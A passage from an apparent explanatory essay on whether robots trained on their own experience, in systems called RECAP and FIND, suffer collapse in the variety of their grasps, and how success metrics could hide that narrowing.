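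Robot data record what actually happened after each action, whereas text generated by a language model can enter the next dataset even if it is false. If a robot drops a cup, for example, the data show a dropped cup. A model that learns to predict the consequences of actions therefore gets accurate data in every round, even when a poor policy collected them. A reliable success label also adds information that the model did not have, which is how RECAP could improve on its demonstrations instead of slowly degrading.

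A robot's own experience, however, includes only the actions it tries. If it stops using the side grasp, that grasp disappears from new data. Collapse, in the sense of lost variety, can therefore still occur, and selecting for success speeds it up compared with random sampling alone. False success labels bring back the other part of the problem, training on data that may not match reality, because a learned judge's verdict can be as wrong as a generated sentence. Training on a model's predictions of what would have happened, or on generated imitations of past terrain like those in the wheeled robot's grip model, can also cause this problem.

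Both real-robot systems keep the original demonstrations in their training data. RECAP adds each round's attempts to them, and FIND trains on batches that mix demonstrations with new attempts. This should help the robot retain grasps that people demonstrated, but it can't preserve a useful grasp that the robot discovered and then stopped using unless those attempts stay in the data too. The proof for linear regression doesn't cover a robot that selects its data by success or works in a changing home, where the old demonstrations gradually become less relevant.

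Success rate and speed, the main measures for both RECAP and FIND, would not show whether the robot had narrowed to a single way of doing each task, because they can rise as this happens. A more informative test would block the robot's usual method after every round of training, for example by putting the cups where it cannot grip them from above, and count how often it still succeeds.
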